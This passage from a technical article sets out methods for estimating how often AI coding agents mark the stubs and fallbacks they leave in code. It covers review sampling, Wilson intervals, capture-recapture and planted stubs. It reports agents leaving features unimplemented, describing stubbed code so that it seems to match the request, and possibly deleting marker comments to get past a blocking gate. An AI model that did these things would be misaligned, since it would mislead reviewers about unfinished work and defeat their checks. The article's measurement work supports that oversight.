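Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with a direct count, because much of the material is already public. The Microsoft team released the finished code from all 18 runs, including the code in which the agents left out eight library features. Cuadron and Gupta released the agents' full records, and their first model found 674 requests where part of the specification was missing. Someone could check those labels, search each change for markers, and see whether the agent's final message mentions the gap. The result would cover only one kind of gap in Python projects, but it would show how many gaps were marked in the code, how many were mentioned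 only in a message, and how many were never mentioned.

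## Measuring the missed share in one's own repository

A team can measure the marked share of its own agents' work by having people check a random sample of changes, including those the marker scan did not flag. Checking is slow, and a sample of 200 changes gives only a rough estimate. A faster method compares what the scan finds with what tests find, but it is inaccurate when both tend to catch the same substitutions.

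### Drawing and labelling a sample

1. List the agent-written changes merged while the model, its instructions and the gate stayed the same, and pick 200 at random.
2. Give reviewers each change and the original request, but not the scan's output.
3. Have the reviewers run the code, compare its behaviour with the request and write down every substitution.
4. When the list is final, check which substitutions carry a marker and which of those the scan found.

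Reviewers who know that the scan flagged a change will probably look harder at it. They will then find a larger share of the marked substitutions than of the unmarked ones, so the marked share will be too high. A comment such as "In a real implementation this would read the calendar" has the same effect, so it helps to remove comments from the reviewers' copy and look at them only in the last step. Nothing can hide a loud stub or an empty body, so some bias will remain.

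The request should be the prompt or ticket that a person wrote. A pull request description is a poor substitute, because an agent that built a fixed-rate converter may describe it as "conversion at a standard rate", which matches the code.

Running the code matters most for fallbacks, which look finished when read, and for libraries, where a reviewer can repeat the Microsoft researchers' no-op ablation.

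Two people should independently label at least part of the sample. Gong and colleagues did this for their 600 pull requests and reached a kappa of 0.892, though they only had to judge whether a description fitted a diff. Fallbacks will probably cause the most disagreement, so a team can decide in advance that a fallback counts as a substitution if the main method doesn't work with the real service.

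Merged changes show what reaches the product. If a gate already blocks markers, few marked substitutions are merged, so the marked share will be near zero no matter how often agents mark their substitutions. To find out how agents write, the team should sample the first version each agent submitted.

### An example with 200 changes

Suppose reviewers check 200 changes and find 20 substitutions, each in a different change. Seven carry a marker, so the marked share is 7/20, or 35%. The scan flags nine changes, of which six contain marked substitutions and three are false alarms. Its recall on marked substitutions is therefore 6/7, but it finds only 6/20, or 30%, of all substitutions.

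Reading only the nine flagged changes would have been much quicker, but the reviewers would have found six substitutions, all with markers, and put the marked share at 100%. They would have got the same answer whether the other 191 changes contained 14 substitutions, as they do here, or none.

Security benchmarks can have the same problem. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compares language models with Snyk's code scanner, shows the scanner finding 100% of every type of vulnerability because the scanner's own findings define the list of vulnerabilities to be found.

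Starting from bug reports would still undercount silent stubs, because they produce fewer complaints than loud ones. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) took its vulnerabilities from bug bounties, penetration tests and engineers' own discoveries, and warns that each source tends to turn up certain kinds of vulnerability.

A team that can't read many clean changes can still read all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, as long as it weights the results. If it reads 200 of 1,900 clean changes, each substitution found in that sample counts as 9.5. The reviewers should get both groups mixed together so that they can't tell which changes the scan flagged.

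### How sure 7 out of 20 is

Another 200 changes might have produced 4 marked substitutions out of 20, or 10. A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range for the true share, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of substitutions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

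(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In Python:

```python
from math import sqrt

def wilson(marked, n, z=1.96):
    p = marked / n
    middle = p + z*z / (2*n)
    spread = z * sqrt(p*(1 - p)/n + z*z / (4*n*n))
    scale = 1 + z*z / n
    return (middle - spread) / scale, (middle + spread) / scale
```

`wilson(7, 20)` returns 0.181 and 0.567, so the marked share is between about 18% and 57%. The sample size *n* is 20, not 200, because changes without a substitution don't show how often substitutions are marked.

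The interval that most textbooks teach is simpler:

*p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The normal-approximation interval is 14% to 56% here, which is not very different from the Wilson interval. But if only one of the 20 substitutions had a marker, it would run from −5% to 15%, and NIST's *Confidence intervals* lists such impossible limits as a drawback of the method. If none had a marker, it would run from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 cases leave no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%.

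Even in large samples, the textbook interval can also contain the true share less often than its stated confidence level. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that a nominal 95% interval contains a true share of 0.5% in 94.5% of samples of 591 cases, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

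Both formulas treat the substitutions as independent. If one change contains eight stubs and the agent put the same comment above each, they are closer to one observation than to eight, and the interval will be too narrow.

The simpler formula is still handy for planning. Solving it for *n*, with a margin of *d* on either side, gives

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a share near 35% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.01, or about 88 substitutions. If one change in ten contains a substitution, the reviewers have to check about 880 changes. At 20 minutes each, that takes nearly 300 hours. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many changes.

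Of the same 200 changes, the scan passed 191, and 14 of those contained a substitution. That is 7.3%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 12%. This figure is less uncertain than the marked share, and many teams will find it more useful because it applies directly to the next change that passes the scan.

### A cheaper estimate from two detectors

Biologists have long counted animals they can't see by catching some, ringing them, releasing them and later catching a second group. If half of the ringed animals are in the second group, that group probably contains about half of the whole population.

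*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software researchers began using the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed. Each inspector's findings count as one catch. For substitutions, the two catches can be the marker scan and a set of behavioural tests, which check what the program does.

Suppose the scan finds 12 substitutions in a batch of changes, the tests find 15, and six are on both lists. The tests found half of the scan's 12, so if they also found half of all the substitutions, the total is 30. As a formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

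total = scan's finds × tests' finds / finds in common = 12 × 15 / 6 = 30

If the scan misses few markers, the marked share is about 12/30, or 40%. The two lists together contain 21 different substitutions, so the estimate of 30 implies that nine more are still in the code.

The 40% is also 6/15, the scan's share of the substitutions that the tests found. The method therefore treats those 15 as a random sample of all substitutions. On that assumption the Wilson interval is 20% to 64%, so the method takes less labour but is no more precise.

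For small counts, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) uses Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 13 × 16 / 7 − 1, or about 29. It also works when the lists have nothing in common, where the ordinary formula would divide by zero.

### When the two detectors catch the same things

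The 15 substitutions the tests found are a fair sample only if tests catch marked and unmarked substitutions equally often. That is doubtful, because the scan and the tests both catch loud stubs easily and have trouble catching fallbacks.

Suppose the batch contains 12 marked substitutions and 28 unmarked ones. The tests catch six of the marked ones (50%) and nine of the unmarked ones (32%). The team sees the same counts as before (12, 15 and 6), so it calculates a total of 30 and a marked share of 40%, when the true total is 40 and the true marked share is 30%.

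Epidemiologists face the same bias when they compare doctors' reports of a disease with laboratory records. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to be reported. If severe cases are also more likely to appear in the laboratory records, the estimated number of cases is too low and the reporting looks more complete than it is.

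The bias can also go the other way. If developers don't write a test for a function because a TODO marks it as unfinished, the tests will miss marked substitutions and the marked share will come out too low.

The counts alone don't show whether two detectors tend to miss the same substitutions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used related methods to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs analysed. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. This is a reason to pair substitution detectors that work differently. A language model that reads comments would be a poor partner for a marker scan, because both depend on the agent having left a written sign of the substitution.

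Estimating loud and silent stubs separately removes some of the bias. Adding a third detector also helps. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use the method, recommends at least three sources because you can't tell from only two whether they depend on each other.

Tests on software documents are a further reason for caution. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, applied several such estimators to documents with a known number of defects. With two or three inspectors, none was accurate enough by their standard, and most underestimated the total. A simulation by el Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, was more favorable. Their preferred estimator worked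 well when its assumptions held, and using it to decide on a second inspection was better than never holding one. Deciding whether to look further seems the right use here as well. An estimate of nine missing substitutions is a good reason to do so, though it is a weak basis for quoting a marked share of 40%.

Someone also has to confirm each find before counting it. If the scan lists 16 entries but only 12 are substitutions, counting all 16 raises the estimated total from 30 to 40. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect when counting how often one part of a computer-checked proof used another. A text search with a precision of 81.8% led to an estimate 1.22 times the true number (1 divided by 0.818).

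False entries on the tests' list distort the marked share. If five ordinary bugs are counted with the 15 substitutions, the share appears to be 6/20, or 30%, instead of 6/15, or 40%. Matching scan hits to failed tests also needs care, because a hit on `free_hours` and a failed test of `travel_minutes` are different finds, even if both functions are in the same file.

### What planted stubs measure

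A team can also test its scan by planting stubs in copies of finished code. If someone replaces 40 working functions with marked stubs and the scan finds 34, its recall on those stubs is 85%. Kinnard tested Swarm Orchestrator this way, injecting 300 known defects into real pull requests. The tool caught 253 of the defects (84%).

The measured recall depends on which stubs are used. If they copy phrases from the scan's own list, recall will be near 100%, so it is better to use comments that agents wrote and that nobody used to build the list. If the detector is a language model, the number of stubs per file also matters. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one vulnerability each, but only 39% in files with nine.

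Planting stubs can't measure how often a team's agents mark their own stubs with a comment, because the person planting them decides how many get one. If that person adds a comment to 30 of 40 stubs, the marked share is 75% whatever the agents do.

Planting unmarked stubs is still useful for estimating how many the reviewers miss. Suppose someone hides ten among the 200 changes and the reviewers find eight. They may also have missed a fifth of the real unmarked substitutions, in which case the total is about 16 rather than the 13 they found. If they found all seven marked substitutions, the marked share drops from 35% to about 30%.

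### When to measure again

A team should repeat the measurement when it changes models, and measure each agent separately if it uses two, because agents differ so much. Gong and colleagues found that the rate of mismatched descriptions ranged from 0.4% for Devin's pull requests to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot's.

New instructions about marking unfinished work and a new gate policy are also reasons to measure again, because either can change how often agents write or delete markers. Results from before and after any of these changes shouldn't be pooled.

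After a change to the gate, the marked share can mislead unless the team also looks at the counts. Here are two possible outcomes of blocking markers:

| In 200 merged changes | Marked | Unmarked | Marked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| After, if agents finish the marked work | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| After, if agents delete the comments | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The marked share falls by about the same amount in both cases, but only in the first does the product contain less unfinished work. The number of unmarked substitutions distinguishes the two, although a rise from 13 to 19 could easily be chance in samples of this size. Reading the earlier versions of the changes that the gate rejected is usually a faster way to find out which case applies than doing another 200 reviews.
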